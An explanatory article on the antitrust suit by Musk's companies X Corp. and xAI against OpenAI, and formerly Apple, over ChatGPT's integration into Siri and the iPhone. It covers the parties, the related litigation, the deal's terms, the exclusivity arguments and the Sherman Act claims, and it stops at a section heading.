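# The antitrust suit by Elon Musk's companies against OpenAI over ChatGPT on the iPhone

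## Who is suing OpenAI, and over what?

Two companies that Elon Musk controls are suing OpenAI, the developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, in the federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. They filed the case on 25 August 2025 and also named Apple as a defendant. They allege that OpenAI and Apple broke US antitrust law by building ChatGPT into the iPhone in a way that shut out rival chatbots, including Musk's Grok. OpenAI answers that the deal is not exclusive. Apple left the case in September 2026 on confidential terms, so OpenAI is now the only defendant. It has asked the judge, Mark Pittman, to decide the case in its favour without a trial. According to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026), he had not ruled as of late November, and he has set a jury trial for 15 March 2027.

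### The parties

X Corp. runs the social network X, which Musk took over in 2022, when it was still called Twitter. The other plaintiff is xAI, Musk's artificial intelligence company, which develops Grok. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, after the suit began. xAI then went by SpaceXAI until November, when it became SpaceX Super Intelligence. Pittman approved the new name for the case on 13 November. Court papers and news reports therefore use three names for the same company, depending on their date. The two plaintiffs belong to the same group. Musk had folded X into his AI company before the suit began, and The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* lists X and Grok among the products of SpaceX's AI unit.

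Musk co-founded the company he is now suing, launching OpenAI as a nonprofit research lab with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever in December 2015. He left its board in 2018. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. In an April 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) alleged that Musk had demanded majority ownership and control of the planned for-profit company, then proposed merging OpenAI into his carmaker Tesla, and left when his co-founders refused both. Musk instead says OpenAI abandoned a charitable mission in order to make money.

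Apple's involvement began on 10 June 2024, when it and OpenAI announced an integration that lets the voice assistant Siri, the text editor Writing Tools and the camera on Apple devices pass a user's request to ChatGPT. Musk objected within hours. In a later filing in the Texas case, OpenAI (2026) quoted his post from that day, in which he threatened to ban Apple devices from his companies if Apple built OpenAI's technology into its operating system. Apple remained a defendant until 14 September 2026, when the plaintiffs resolved their claims against it and kept those against OpenAI, as Katz (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*.

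The two remaining sides still do business with each other. SpaceX owns Grok Build, a coding tool formerly known as Cursor, which runs partly on OpenAI's models. In August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract to supply them because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. The Standard reported that OpenAI instead signed a new contract in early December, with stronger protections covering how SpaceX may use the models and their output.

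### How a private antitrust suit works

Musk's companies are suing under a federal law that lets any business injured by an antitrust violation bring its own suit. No government agency is a party to the case.

Such a suit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiffs allege facts and name the laws they say were broken. They do not have to prove anything yet. The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss, which argues that the plaintiffs would have no valid claim even if everything in the complaint were true. The judge assumes that it is true when ruling on the motion. OpenAI and Apple both filed such motions in the autumn of 2025, and Judge Pittman denied them on 13 November. He gave almost no reasons. iClarified quotes him as finding the issues "more well-suited" to summary judgment, and he added that nobody should read the order as a view on the merits. The denial is therefore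 weak evidence that the plaintiffs have a good case.

The next stage is discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence. Each side can demand documents from the other, send written questions, and take depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before the trial. A side can also serve a "request for admission", which requires the opponent to admit a stated fact, deny it, or explain in detail why it can do neither. If one side thinks the other is withholding something, it can ask the judge to intervene. OpenAI did so in February 2026, after it had asked Musk's companies to admit that their staff used self-deleting messages to discuss matters relevant to the case. The companies had denied it, saying they knew of no such messages. OpenAI called that answer evasive because deleted messages leave no record.

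Once the evidence has been gathered, either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. The judge may grant it only if the evidence leaves no genuine dispute about any fact that matters to the outcome. He does not decide which witnesses to believe, and where the evidence allows two readings he must adopt the one that favours the party resisting the motion. The case is now at this stage. OpenAI argues that the evidence shows a non-exclusive deal, which would leave a jury nothing to decide. Musk's companies replied on 21 October 2026. According to Koenig (2026), in *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix IPhone Placement Antitrust Case*, they argue that whether the deal was exclusive and whether it completely closed the market to rivals are factual disputes for the jury. The plaintiffs have the easier task at this stage, because they only have to show that a reasonable juror could side with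 them.

At trial, the plaintiffs must convince the jury that each part of their claim is more likely true than not. The jury decides the facts and the amount of any loss. The judge instructs the jury on the law and alone decides whether to issue an injunction, a court order to stop the unlawful conduct. The losing side can appeal.

### The vocabulary of the case

Antitrust lawyers use several ordinary-sounding words in a narrow sense, and most of the dispute turns on them.

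Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of monopolising a market for chatbots that run on generative AI, meaning software that composes text or images on request. In an antitrust case, the relevant market is the set of products that buyers treat as substitutes. If a rise in the price of one brand of cola sends its drinkers to other colas, all of them are in one market. If it sends many of them to lemonade, the market is wider than cola. The definition matters because a court measures a firm's power only within the relevant market, and the same firm can look dominant in a narrow market but ordinary in a broad one.

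Monopoly power is the power to control prices or exclude competitors in that market. A company may lawfully have this power, for instance because it makes the best product and wins nearly every customer, but it breaks antitrust law if it gains or keeps the power by shutting competitors out.

One way to shut them out is exclusive dealing, in which one firm agrees, explicitly or in effect, not to deal with another's rivals. A contract with no exclusivity clause may still be exclusive in effect if its other terms leave no practical room for a competitor. Many exclusive deals are legal, and courts look at the share of the market they tie up, called the foreclosure. Suppose a brewer signs exclusive contracts with pubs that sell a tenth of a city's beer. Other brewers can still reach the remaining nine tenths, and a judge would probably see little harm. If the pubs sold two thirds of the beer,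 the rivals might not survive.

Musk's companies add a theory that is specific to AI. They say that developers learn from prompts, the questions and requests that users send to a chatbot. In this data feedback loop, more users send more prompts, the prompts improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. The plaintiffs therefore complain about losing prompts from iPhone users as well as losing customers. iClarified reports their claim that the deal cut Grok and others off from billions of prompts they need to grow. A modest early advantage could become a lasting one if the loop is real and strong, but the lost prompts matter much less if it is weak.

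Even a plaintiff who proves that a deal was unlawful must also show antitrust injury, which is harm caused by the loss of competition. A shop that loses its customers to a cheaper shop next door has no claim, because competition caused the loss. JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit* identifies this requirement as a significant hurdle for xAI, which has to separate Grok's losses caused by the iPhone deal from what Grok would have lost to a popular rival anyway.

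A plaintiff who meets all of these requirements receives treble damages, which are three times the proven loss. Musk's companies are asking for billions of dollars and a permanent injunction.

### Musk's other litigation with OpenAI

The Texas case is one of several lawsuits against OpenAI. The best known concerns OpenAI's nonprofit origins, and *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI* (Johnivan, 2025) traces how it began. Musk first sued in February 2024, withdrew the suit, and filed a similar one that August, which went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, California. In February 2025, while the case was pending, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI, and its board rejected the offer. A month later, Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before a trial.

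By November 2024, Musk's complaint had grown to 26 claims, some of them under antitrust law. *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft* (Atkins, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the judge put the antitrust claims on hold indefinitely so that the dispute over the nonprofit could go first. A year later, just before jury selection, Musk dropped his fraud claims to simplify the case, and Fortune (2026) reported that only two of the 26 claims were going to trial. In those two, Musk argued that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched itself.

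On 18 May 2026 nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had brought both claims too late. The verdict was advisory because the judge decides claims of this type, and Gonzalez Rogers adopted it two days later. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that the instructions on the verdict form required jurors to stop once they found a claim late, so neither they nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal. Since other parts of the case were still open, he first asked the judge to make the ruling on these two claims final. She had not done so by August 2026, and he had not filed a notice of appeal.

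The antitrust claims then resumed. They concern OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, not the iPhone. Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI discouraged its investors from backing competitors, and that Microsoft's exclusive rights to license OpenAI's technology and supply its computing power held rivals back. In an order of 10 June 2026, Gonzalez Rogers pointed to the "fierce competition" in AI and questioned whether the claims could stand, but she found the earlier briefs too thin to rule on and asked for new ones. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) says it is unclear whether the claims will get far. Gonzalez Rogers's remark about competition does not bind Pittman, who is considering a different contract and different evidence. Still, OpenAI could make much the same point in Texas, where the plaintiffs also have to show that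 it holds, or threatens to gain, the power to keep competitors out.

OpenAI countersued Musk and xAI in the Oakland case in April 2025, describing his takeover offer as a sham meant to disrupt its business. It accuses them of unfair competition under California law and of interfering with its prospective business relationships. Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the counterclaims, as PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI’s Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed* reported, and Musk and xAI filed their denial on 10 August 2026. On 1 July 2026 she had appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate a settlement of everything left in the case. If the talks fail, Proctor is to help her manage the remaining claims, especially the antitrust ones. Both sides' claims were still open in August.

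xAI has fared worse in a separate suit in San Francisco, in which it accused OpenAI of hiring away its engineers to obtain trade secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in February 2026. She said that xAI had merely pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time. xAI tried again in March with a narrower theory. A former engineer, Xuechen Li, had allegedly revealed training methods for the Grok 4 model to OpenAI's engineers in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed that version on 15 June and did not allow another attempt. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* identifies two defects that she found. xAI had given no facts to show that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that it was hearing trade secrets, and a company that passively receives a secret has not "acquired" it in the sense the statute requires.

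On 13 July xAI gave notice of an appeal. Blumberg reports in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on* that, hours later, OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs, arguing that the case "should never have been filed". Three days earlier, Apple had sued OpenAI over trade secrets while the two were still co-defendants in Fort Worth.

### The "lawfare" charge

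OpenAI regards all of this as one campaign. When it asked Pittman to dismiss the Texas case, it accused Musk of "lawfare", or using lawsuits as a weapon against a competitor. MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over Apple agreement* (2025) quotes its argument that the plaintiffs wanted to give a "business grievance a legal patina". In its February 2026 filing, OpenAI called Musk and his companies "serial litigants" and counted more than 1,000 cases involving them in five years, though that number includes cases in which other people sued them. On its website, OpenAI calls Musk's claims baseless and lists as proof the Oakland verdict, the San Francisco dismissal, and a complaint that Brazil's competition regulator rejected in May.

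Musk's history with OpenAI gives reason to doubt that he is acting out of concern for iPhone users. He tried to control the company, later tried to buy it, and now owns a direct competitor. But a rival's motive does not decide whether a deal broke antitrust law. Competitors bring many private antitrust cases because they are often the first to be hurt by exclusion and have the money to fight it, and most of them hope to gain something. Whatever Musk's motives, his companies should lose unless Apple and OpenAI closed off a large part of the market, which would have deprived users of a choice. The plaintiffs' October brief pressed exclusivity and foreclosure, which both depend on the contract and the market.

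Musk's earlier defeats also prove less than OpenAI claims. He lost in Oakland because he sued too late, and the trade-secret suit in San Francisco failed because xAI alleged too few facts. Neither ruling addressed the iPhone deal. The Texas complaint has already passed the stage at which the trade-secret suit failed, although the court's order was very brief.

The charge is stronger as an argument about injury. If ChatGPT's popularity is what hurt Grok, the plaintiffs have only a business grievance, which the antitrust injury rule is meant to keep out of court. Musk's motives may also come up when jurors weigh his testimony, if he testifies. OpenAI is seeking a remedy for the alleged harassment itself through its counterclaims in Oakland.

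## What did Apple and OpenAI agree to, and was the deal exclusive?

Apple agreed to build ChatGPT into its own software as an optional feature. In the almost two years since the launch, Apple has not added any other chatbot in the same way, and Musk's companies take this as evidence that the deal is exclusive. Apple and OpenAI say the contract left Apple free to add others.

### How a request reaches ChatGPT

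Apple calls the integration the ChatGPT extension and leaves it off by default. To turn it on, a user has to open Settings, find the ChatGPT entry and follow the on-screen instructions.

After that, Siri can pass requests on in two ways, according to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*. If the user says "Ask ChatGPT to write a poem", Siri sends the request straight to ChatGPT. If the user just asks a question and Apple's software judges that ChatGPT might have a useful answer, Siri offers to pass the question on, and the user accepts or declines. An approved request goes to ChatGPT with any attached photo or document and a few details such as the country, time zone, language and type of device. Apple hides the phone's IP address (its identifying number on the internet) and supplies only an approximate location. Siri then presents ChatGPT's answer, so the user doesn't have to open the ChatGPT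 app.

Apple controls which ordinary questions can reach ChatGPT, because those that Siri handles alone are never sent to OpenAI. Users can turn off Siri's request for confirmation before it sends a question to ChatGPT, but on iOS 26, the 2025 version of the iPhone's operating system, Siri still asks before sending photos or files, according to OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*.

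The procedure is stricter in Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant that Apple offers as a test version in iOS 27. Users must ask for ChatGPT explicitly each time, and they cannot turn off the confirmation. Siri AI also has its own app, which uses Siri by default. *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (Mendes, 2026) reported that users can switch to ChatGPT there at any time.

Users can also reach ChatGPT through Apple features other than Siri. In Writing Tools, a user describes a text and ChatGPT drafts it. With Visual Intelligence, Apple's camera feature, the user points the phone at an object and sends ChatGPT a question about it. ChatGPT can also make pictures in Apple's Image Playground. The extension works on iPhones, iPads and Macs, but only on those that support Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* lists 33 iPhone models that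 can run iOS 27. The extension works on 14 of them, starting with the iPhone 15 Pro. The Star's *Apple, OpenAI ask US judge to dismiss Musk's suit over competition claims* (2025) quotes OpenAI's 2025 motion to dismiss, which describes the integration as "an option for certain features on certain iPhones". The list of models gives that description some support, but it doesn't show how many of each model are in use, and newer phones may be over-represented among heavy users of chatbots.

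### What OpenAI may store and train on

Users can choose whether to link a ChatGPT account, and the privacy terms depend on whether they do. Without a linked account, OpenAI may use the request only to answer it. Apple says OpenAI must not store the request or the response unless the law requires it, and must not use the information to train its models.

For users who sign in, OpenAI's ordinary account rules apply, so OpenAI may log their requests, attachments and history and train its models on them. Users can prevent the training by turning off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting or by using a temporary chat, according to OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple’s integrations*. Business accounts have separate privacy commitments. If a user without a linked account continues a Siri conversation in the ChatGPT app or on its website, OpenAI's general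 privacy policy then applies.

Apple's published terms stop OpenAI from collecting Siri users' data or training on it only if those users have not linked an account. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que ChatGPT tenía un bajo rendimiento en Siri* (2026) omits this condition and reports that the agreement did not let OpenAI do either. *OpenAI mocks Musk's math in suit over iPhone/ChatGPT integration* (Belanger, 2025) is more exact, reporting that users have to opt in to the integration and then link an account before OpenAI can train on what they ask.

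These terms weaken but do not disprove the plaintiffs' theory of a data feedback loop. OpenAI can train directly only on prompts from linked accounts, and the key usage figures are blacked out in its public filing. OpenAI did hope to gain signed-in users. SMARTmania's *Propadák jako alibi?*, a Czech report on the filing, says that OpenAI had forecast how many new weekly active signed-in accounts the integration would bring, and cut the forecast in January 2025.

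Apple would probably have held xAI to the same terms as OpenAI. xAI could then have trained Grok on an iPhone user's prompts only if the user had linked a Grok account. It therefore couldn't have trained on some of the prompts that went to ChatGPT, even if Grok had received them.

### The terms of the deal

The full contract is not public. The best account of it is OpenAI's partly redacted motion for summary judgment, filed on 22 September 2026. According to SMARTmania, OpenAI originally wanted two years of mutual exclusivity, but Apple refused. The companies signed on 4 May 2024, five weeks before they announced the partnership. At Apple's insistence, the contract included an express non-exclusivity clause, which allows Apple to integrate competing services and develop similar ones of its own. ChatGPT went live in Apple Intelligence on 11 December 2024.

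The account of the negotiation helps OpenAI argue that the deal was not exclusive. If the contract merely lacked an exclusivity clause, Musk's companies could argue that both sides had taken exclusivity for granted. That is much harder to argue if OpenAI asked for exclusivity and Apple refused. But the same account shows that OpenAI wanted to be the only chatbot in the iPhone, at least for a time, and Musk's companies could use that as evidence of its intentions.

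Apple reportedly pays OpenAI no cash under the deal. Musk's companies allege that Apple and OpenAI planned to share revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions. Such sales are possible because people can upgrade their ChatGPT plan from an Apple device, and subscribers can use their paid features through Siri. According to Infobae, OpenAI says its only possible gain was a "halo effect", in which people who encountered ChatGPT through Siri might later become regular users or paying subscribers. OpenAI says this never happened.

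A share of subscription revenue would give Apple a reason to promote ChatGPT, but a weaker reason to keep every other chatbot out, because Apple could have asked Google or xAI for a similar share. The allegation would help the plaintiffs much more if adding a competitor would reduce or end Apple's share, but no such term has become public.

### Exclusive by contract or exclusive in practice?

A pub that sells only one lager has an exclusive deal if it promised the brewer not to stock others, but not if the landlord simply never ordered a second. A contract may also allow other lagers but offer a rebate so large for selling only one that the landlord would be foolish to stock more. Courts can treat that arrangement as exclusive in effect, so the non-exclusivity clause alone does not settle whether Apple and OpenAI's deal was exclusive.

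The plaintiffs' complaint calls the deal an "exclusive arrangement" that made ChatGPT the only generative AI chatbot integrated into the iPhone. Their best evidence is that ChatGPT was the only one when they sued and still was in September 2026, when Infobae noted that Apple had never launched a Siri extension for another chatbot. Apple had said at the outset that it wanted to add more providers, such as Google's Gemini, but 9to5Mac reports that this never happened. iPhone users therefore could not have Siri consult Grok, whatever the contract allowed.

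Musk's companies also allege that xAI asked Apple to integrate Grok and that Apple refused. OpenAI disputes this in its September motion, saying, according to Infobae, that Musk never tried to add Grok to Siri in the way ChatGPT was added, even though no exclusivity agreement prevented it. Both statements could be true if xAI asked for some other kind of access. The plaintiffs now need evidence of the request, and there would normally be an email or a witness.

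Even proof that Apple refused would not show why. The plaintiffs' case would be strongest if Apple had cited its obligations to OpenAI, and weak if Apple had doubts about Grok's quality or safety or simply did not want another partner yet. While it was still a defendant, Apple made a version of this latter argument, describing OpenAI as its initial partner and saying it had no duty to work with every chatbot, according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal* (2025). Technical obstacles look less promising as an explanation, because OpenAI offered to give up any argument that its source code made other integrations infeasible, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026).

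The plaintiffs also rely on testimony by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Apple had chosen ChatGPT. Apple did choose ChatGPT first, but choosing one supplier does not amount to promising to reject the others. Pichai has also spoken of talks with Apple about Gemini, and MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026) says Apple had been working on a deal that would let Siri hand questions to Gemini. Apple would have had little reason to pursue that deal if it had promised OpenAI to keep Google out.

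Since their first filings, Apple and OpenAI have denied that the deal is exclusive. In its motion to dismiss, Apple called the agreement "expressly not exclusive" and said it was widely known that Apple intended to work with other chatbots. OpenAI argued in its own motion that material in the plaintiffs' complaint contradicted the claim of exclusivity, MLex reported.

The defendants can also point out that Grok, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all have iPhone apps in the App Store, and that these work on older phones that cannot run the ChatGPT extension. Infobae reports that, by OpenAI's account, users opened the separate ChatGPT app more often than they called ChatGPT through Siri, because turning on the integration took several steps. If ChatGPT reached most of its iPhone users through its app, competitors with apps had access to the more important route.

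However, a chatbot built into the operating system can reach users in ways that a separate app cannot. Siri can suggest ChatGPT to someone who was not thinking of using a chatbot, and Writing Tools offers it while the user is typing in another app. Grok's app cannot do either. So the plaintiffs can fairly say that Apple gave ChatGPT a privilege that it gave no other chatbot. The value of that privilege depends on how many prompts came through the integration, which is a separate dispute.

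### What Apple did next

In January 2026 Apple announced a multi-year agreement with Google, under which it will base future versions of its own AI models on Gemini and use Google's cloud computing (ETV Bharat, *Apple To Let Users Choose Third-Party AI Models To Power Siri*, 2026). Apple had also built a Claude model into Xcode, the program developers use to write software for Apple devices.

SMARTmania treats the Google agreement as Apple making use of the non-exclusivity clause, which is partly right. OpenAI could not stop Apple from turning to its largest competitor for the technology behind Siri itself, arguably a more valuable position than the one ChatGPT holds. But Gemini powers Siri under Apple's name, and an iPhone user who wants an answer from an outside chatbot still has only ChatGPT. The Google agreement therefore fits the part of the clause that lets Apple develop its own services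 better than the part that lets it integrate competing ones. Musk's companies can argue that the position they were denied is still open only to OpenAI.

In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Apple intended to let chatbot apps from the App Store answer questions through Siri, much as ChatGPT does. Under the plan, called Extensions, users would manage the chatbots in a settings menu. Shrivastava (2026), in *With iOS 27, Apple may open Siri to Gemini, Claude, more*, notes that this could spare Apple from negotiating a separate partnership with each company. By May the reported plan also covered Writing Tools and Image Playground.

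Apple then held its annual developer conference in June without announcing the feature. Pritchard (2026), in *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance*, listed it as the important feature still missing from iOS 27. According to Republic World's *Why Apple Left Its Smartest New Feature For Siri Out*, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman found a working settings panel and an App Store section for AI extensions in the test version of iOS 27, but Apple had switched both off. Apple's instructions for the released version now direct Siri AI users to a menu called Extensions, and ChatGPT is the only chatbot mentioned in those instructions.

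The plan helps OpenAI because Apple could hardly have built the feature if it had promised to keep other chatbots out. Apple had also talked of adding more providers well before anyone sued, so it did not invent the idea as a defence. The delay matters more for the plaintiffs, because Grok gained nothing from an intention that Apple announced in 2024 and still had not carried out in the autumn of 2026. Press reports also help them somewhat, since MacRumors wrote that the change would end OpenAI's "exclusive partnership" with Apple. But reporters seem to use the phrase to describe what users see on their phones, so it is weak evidence of what the contract required.

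Republic World suggests three reasons for Apple's silence in June. Apple was resisting EU demands to open its system to outside assistants, citing privacy, and a feature that did so voluntarily would have weakened its argument. It also wanted attention on its relaunched Siri. Finally, its relations with OpenAI had deteriorated. OpenAI was reportedly preparing legal action over Apple's restrictions on ChatGPT, and reducing ChatGPT to one option among several could have worsened the dispute.

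That last explanation would help Musk's companies most. If Apple held other chatbots back to avoid a fight with OpenAI, the partnership did help keep them out, even though the contract allowed them in. But this explanation is an outlet's reading of Apple's motives, and the other two reasons have nothing to do with protecting ChatGPT. It also concerns June 2026, while the plaintiffs complain of exclusion that began in 2024. They would need an internal document or a witness from Apple to rely on it.

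No regulator has so far forced Apple to open Siri. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which lets the European Commission impose special duties on large technology platforms, covers virtual assistants in principle, but Constantin (2026) points out in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims* that the Commission has never designated one. Apple could therefore decide when to open Siri and to whom.

### The arguments now before the judge

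OpenAI argues in its September motion that the deal was never exclusive, because Apple refused exclusivity and the contract expressly rules it out. It also argues that even an exclusive deal could not have harmed competition, because hardly anyone reached ChatGPT through Siri. TechRadar's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT in Siri was ‘dramatically underperforming’* quotes the motion's description of the effect on competitors as "indisputably de minimis", meaning too small to matter legally.

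OpenAI adds that it is the only party with evidence of having been disadvantaged by the agreement. The remark is partly rhetorical, but OpenAI does have a real grievance. AppleInsider's *ChatGPT as an extension in Siri dramatically underperformed, says OpenAI* (2026) reports that the arrangement went so badly that OpenAI considered suing Apple. The dispute makes it harder to picture the two companies working closely together to protect ChatGPT, but it does not clear them, because the deal could also have hurt a third company.

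The motion also cites xAI's failed complaint in Brazil, where, according to OpenAI, the competition regulator found no exclusivity. That finding has some value because a public body with no stake in the outcome considered the same partnership. But the regulator applied Brazilian law, Pittman does not have to follow its decision, and the summary comes from OpenAI, which benefits from the finding.

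Musk's companies answered in October that a jury should decide whether the deal was exclusive, Koenig reported. Their argument is weakest on the contract itself, because Pittman can read the clause, and if it is as clear as OpenAI says, a jury has little to add. Their argument is stronger on what happened after the signing, which raises questions of fact: whether xAI asked for an integration, why Apple said no, and whether money or pressure from OpenAI made the clause meaningless.

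To reach a jury on those questions, the plaintiffs have to show Pittman evidence that the deal influenced Apple's decisions. The absence of other chatbots could reflect that influence, but it is equally consistent with Apple moving slowly and wanting to rebuild Siri first. No public evidence so far shows that Apple rejected a chatbot because of OpenAI. If the plaintiffs found such evidence in discovery, it would help their case more than anything in the contract.

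## Which laws is OpenAI accused of breaking, and what must be proved?

Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of violating the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law since 1890, and similar Texas laws. For some claims, they must prove that OpenAI made an unlawful agreement with Apple. For others, they must prove that OpenAI has monopoly power or was trying to get it.

### The plaintiffs' theory

The complaint portrays Apple and OpenAI as two monopolists. Apple allegedly fears the "super app", a single app that combines messaging, payments, shopping and much else, as WeChat does in China. People who do everything inside one app get much the same experience on any phone, so they have less reason to pay for an iPhone. Musk's companies argue that generative AI makes super apps far more capable, and Musk has long wanted to turn X into one. OpenAI allegedly fears that a rival chatbot with enough users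 and prompts could catch up with ChatGPT.

The plaintiffs say the deal protected both companies. Apple made ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the iPhone's own software, and OpenAI received prompts that its rivals did not. Without those prompts, they argue, Grok improved more slowly, and a weaker Grok made X less of a threat to the iPhone. JURIST reports that they also accuse Apple of pushing Grok down the App Store rankings and delaying its updates while favouring ChatGPT.

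The Apple half of this theory resembles a case that the US Justice Department and 16 state and district attorneys general brought in March 2024. They accuse Apple of monopolising smartphones, partly by holding back super apps. According to Mintz's *Judge Allows Justice Department’s iPhone Monopolization Suit to Proceed* (2025), a federal court in New Jersey refused to dismiss that case on 30 June 2025, eight weeks before Musk's companies sued. The court did not decide whether the theory is true.

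If Apple feared that AI would make phones matter less, as the theory holds, it is odd that it chose to strengthen the most popular chatbot. ChatGPT is at least as likely as X to become a super app, and in 2025 OpenAI bought a hardware company co-founded by Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief. Apple might instead have preferred to spread its users among several chatbots. Musk's companies could answer that Apple needed a chatbot quickly and kept control of the connection, since it decides which questions Siri passes on. But that would give Apple an ordinary commercial reason for the deal, which is close to the defendants' own account.

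The allegations about OpenAI are easier to believe than those about Apple, because a market leader gains when its rivals get less data and OpenAI asked Apple for exclusivity. Now that Apple has left the case, the plaintiffs no longer need to prove that it monopolised smartphones, but a jury may still want to know why Apple would have helped OpenAI keep rivals out.

### The ten claims

The complaint makes ten claims. The table groups the Texas ones together because they follow much the same rules as the federal ones.

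| Claim | Law | Brought against | Since Apple's exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in restraint of trade | Sherman Act, Section 1 | Apple and OpenAI | Continues against OpenAI |
| Monopolising smartphones (claim two) | Sherman Act, Section 2 | Apple | Over |
| Attempting to monopolise smartphones (claim three) | Sherman Act, Section 2 | Apple | Over |
| Monopolising chatbots | Sherman Act, Section 2 | OpenAI | Continues |
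| Attempting to monopolise chatbots | Sherman Act, Section 2 | OpenAI | Continues |
| Conspiring to monopolise | Sherman Act, Section 2 | Apple and OpenAI | Continues against OpenAI |
| Claims under state law | Texas law, including the Business and Commerce Code | Apple and OpenAI | Continue against OpenAI |

Brewer (2026), in *SpaceXAI Drops Apple In Antitrust Claims For OpenAI Deal*, reported that the plaintiffs kept their claims against OpenAI intact. They can do so even where a claim alleges a joint wrong, because antitrust law lets a plaintiff sue only one party to an unlawful agreement. The case still partly concerns smartphones. CTV News' *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp’s lawsuit for now* describes the alleged conspiracy as covering both smartphones and chatbots.

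### What each claim requires

**Agreement in restraint of trade.** Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Pittman must follow the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. That court requires proof that the defendant took part in a conspiracy and that the conspiracy restrained trade in a particular market. An ordinary signed contract counts as a conspiracy.

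Apple and OpenAI signed a contract, but OpenAI says it expressly allows other chatbots. The plaintiffs therefore need evidence of an unwritten understanding to exclude other chatbots, or of contract terms with the same effect. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court required evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently. If Apple moved slowly for its own reasons, that was not an agreement with OpenAI.

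A company can violate Section 2 of the Sherman Act without making an agreement with anyone else. To prove monopolisation, the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI has monopoly power and that it gained or kept that power through anticompetitive conduct. The model jury instructions in *Section 2 of The Sherman Act* cite the Supreme Court's 2004 ruling in *Verizon v. Trinko* for the second requirement. Even if a jury accepted the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI has 80 percent of the market, it would still have to find that OpenAI had acted anticompetitively to gain or keep its monopoly power.

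The plaintiffs can fall back on a claim of **attempted monopolisation** if OpenAI turns out to be large but not yet a monopolist. *Jury Instructions* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky lists the elements of this claim as exclusionary or restrictive conduct, specific intent, and a dangerous probability of success. To prove specific intent, the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI aimed to control the market or destroy competition in it, which is more than wanting to beat its rivals.

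OpenAI's request for exclusivity could still matter even though Apple refused it, because of a Fifth Circuit precedent. In 1982 the president of American Airlines telephoned the head of Braniff, its main competitor at Dallas–Fort Worth airport, and proposed that both raise their fares. Braniff's head refused. The Fifth Circuit held in *United States v. American Airlines* (1984) that a rejected proposal could still be attempted monopolisation. Musk's companies could argue that Apple's refusal does not clear OpenAI either.

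The analogy is imperfect, though, because competitors who agree on prices almost always break the law, whereas a supplier who asks a distributor for two years of exclusivity is often proposing something legal. The judges also stressed that American and Braniff together would have controlled the market as soon as Braniff agreed. OpenAI's request is therefore better evidence of what it wanted than of an offence in itself.

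**Conspiracy to monopolise.** The plaintiffs must prove that Apple and OpenAI agreed to create or preserve a monopoly, that they specifically intended that result, that at least one of them acted to carry out the agreement, and that it affected a substantial amount of interstate commerce. This looks like the hardest of the surviving claims to prove. OpenAI says Apple insisted on being free to add ChatGPT's competitors, which Apple would be unlikely to do if it intended to give OpenAI a monopoly.

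**The Texas claims.** JURIST quotes the allegation that the defendants engaged in a "contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade", which closely follows the wording of Section 1. Courts must interpret Texas's antitrust statute in harmony with federal decisions on comparable laws, so these claims will probably succeed or fail with the federal ones. A plaintiff who wins damages under federal law cannot collect again under the Texas statute for substantially the same conduct.

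The Texas law is narrower in its geographic reach. In *The Coca-Cola Company v. Harmar Bottling Company*, bottlers of a rival cola challenged agreements that gave Coke preferred displays and promotions in shops in several states. The Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the state's law generally did not cover their injuries outside Texas. A dissenting judge thought this limit pointless, because most states model their antitrust laws on the federal one. The majority also found no proof that the agreements had harmed competition in Texas. That finding helps OpenAI, because a prominent place on a phone is fairly similar to the displays Coke had in shops.

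Pittman will have to turn these rules into jury instructions without a standard text from his own circuit. The Fifth Circuit District Judges Association's *Pattern Jury Instructions (Civil Cases)* (2014) dropped the antitrust chapter because the drafting committee considered the old one "no longer trustworthy" and antitrust cases too rare to justify a new one. The two sides will therefore probably argue over the wording, especially over what makes a deal exclusive in practice.

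### The rule of reason

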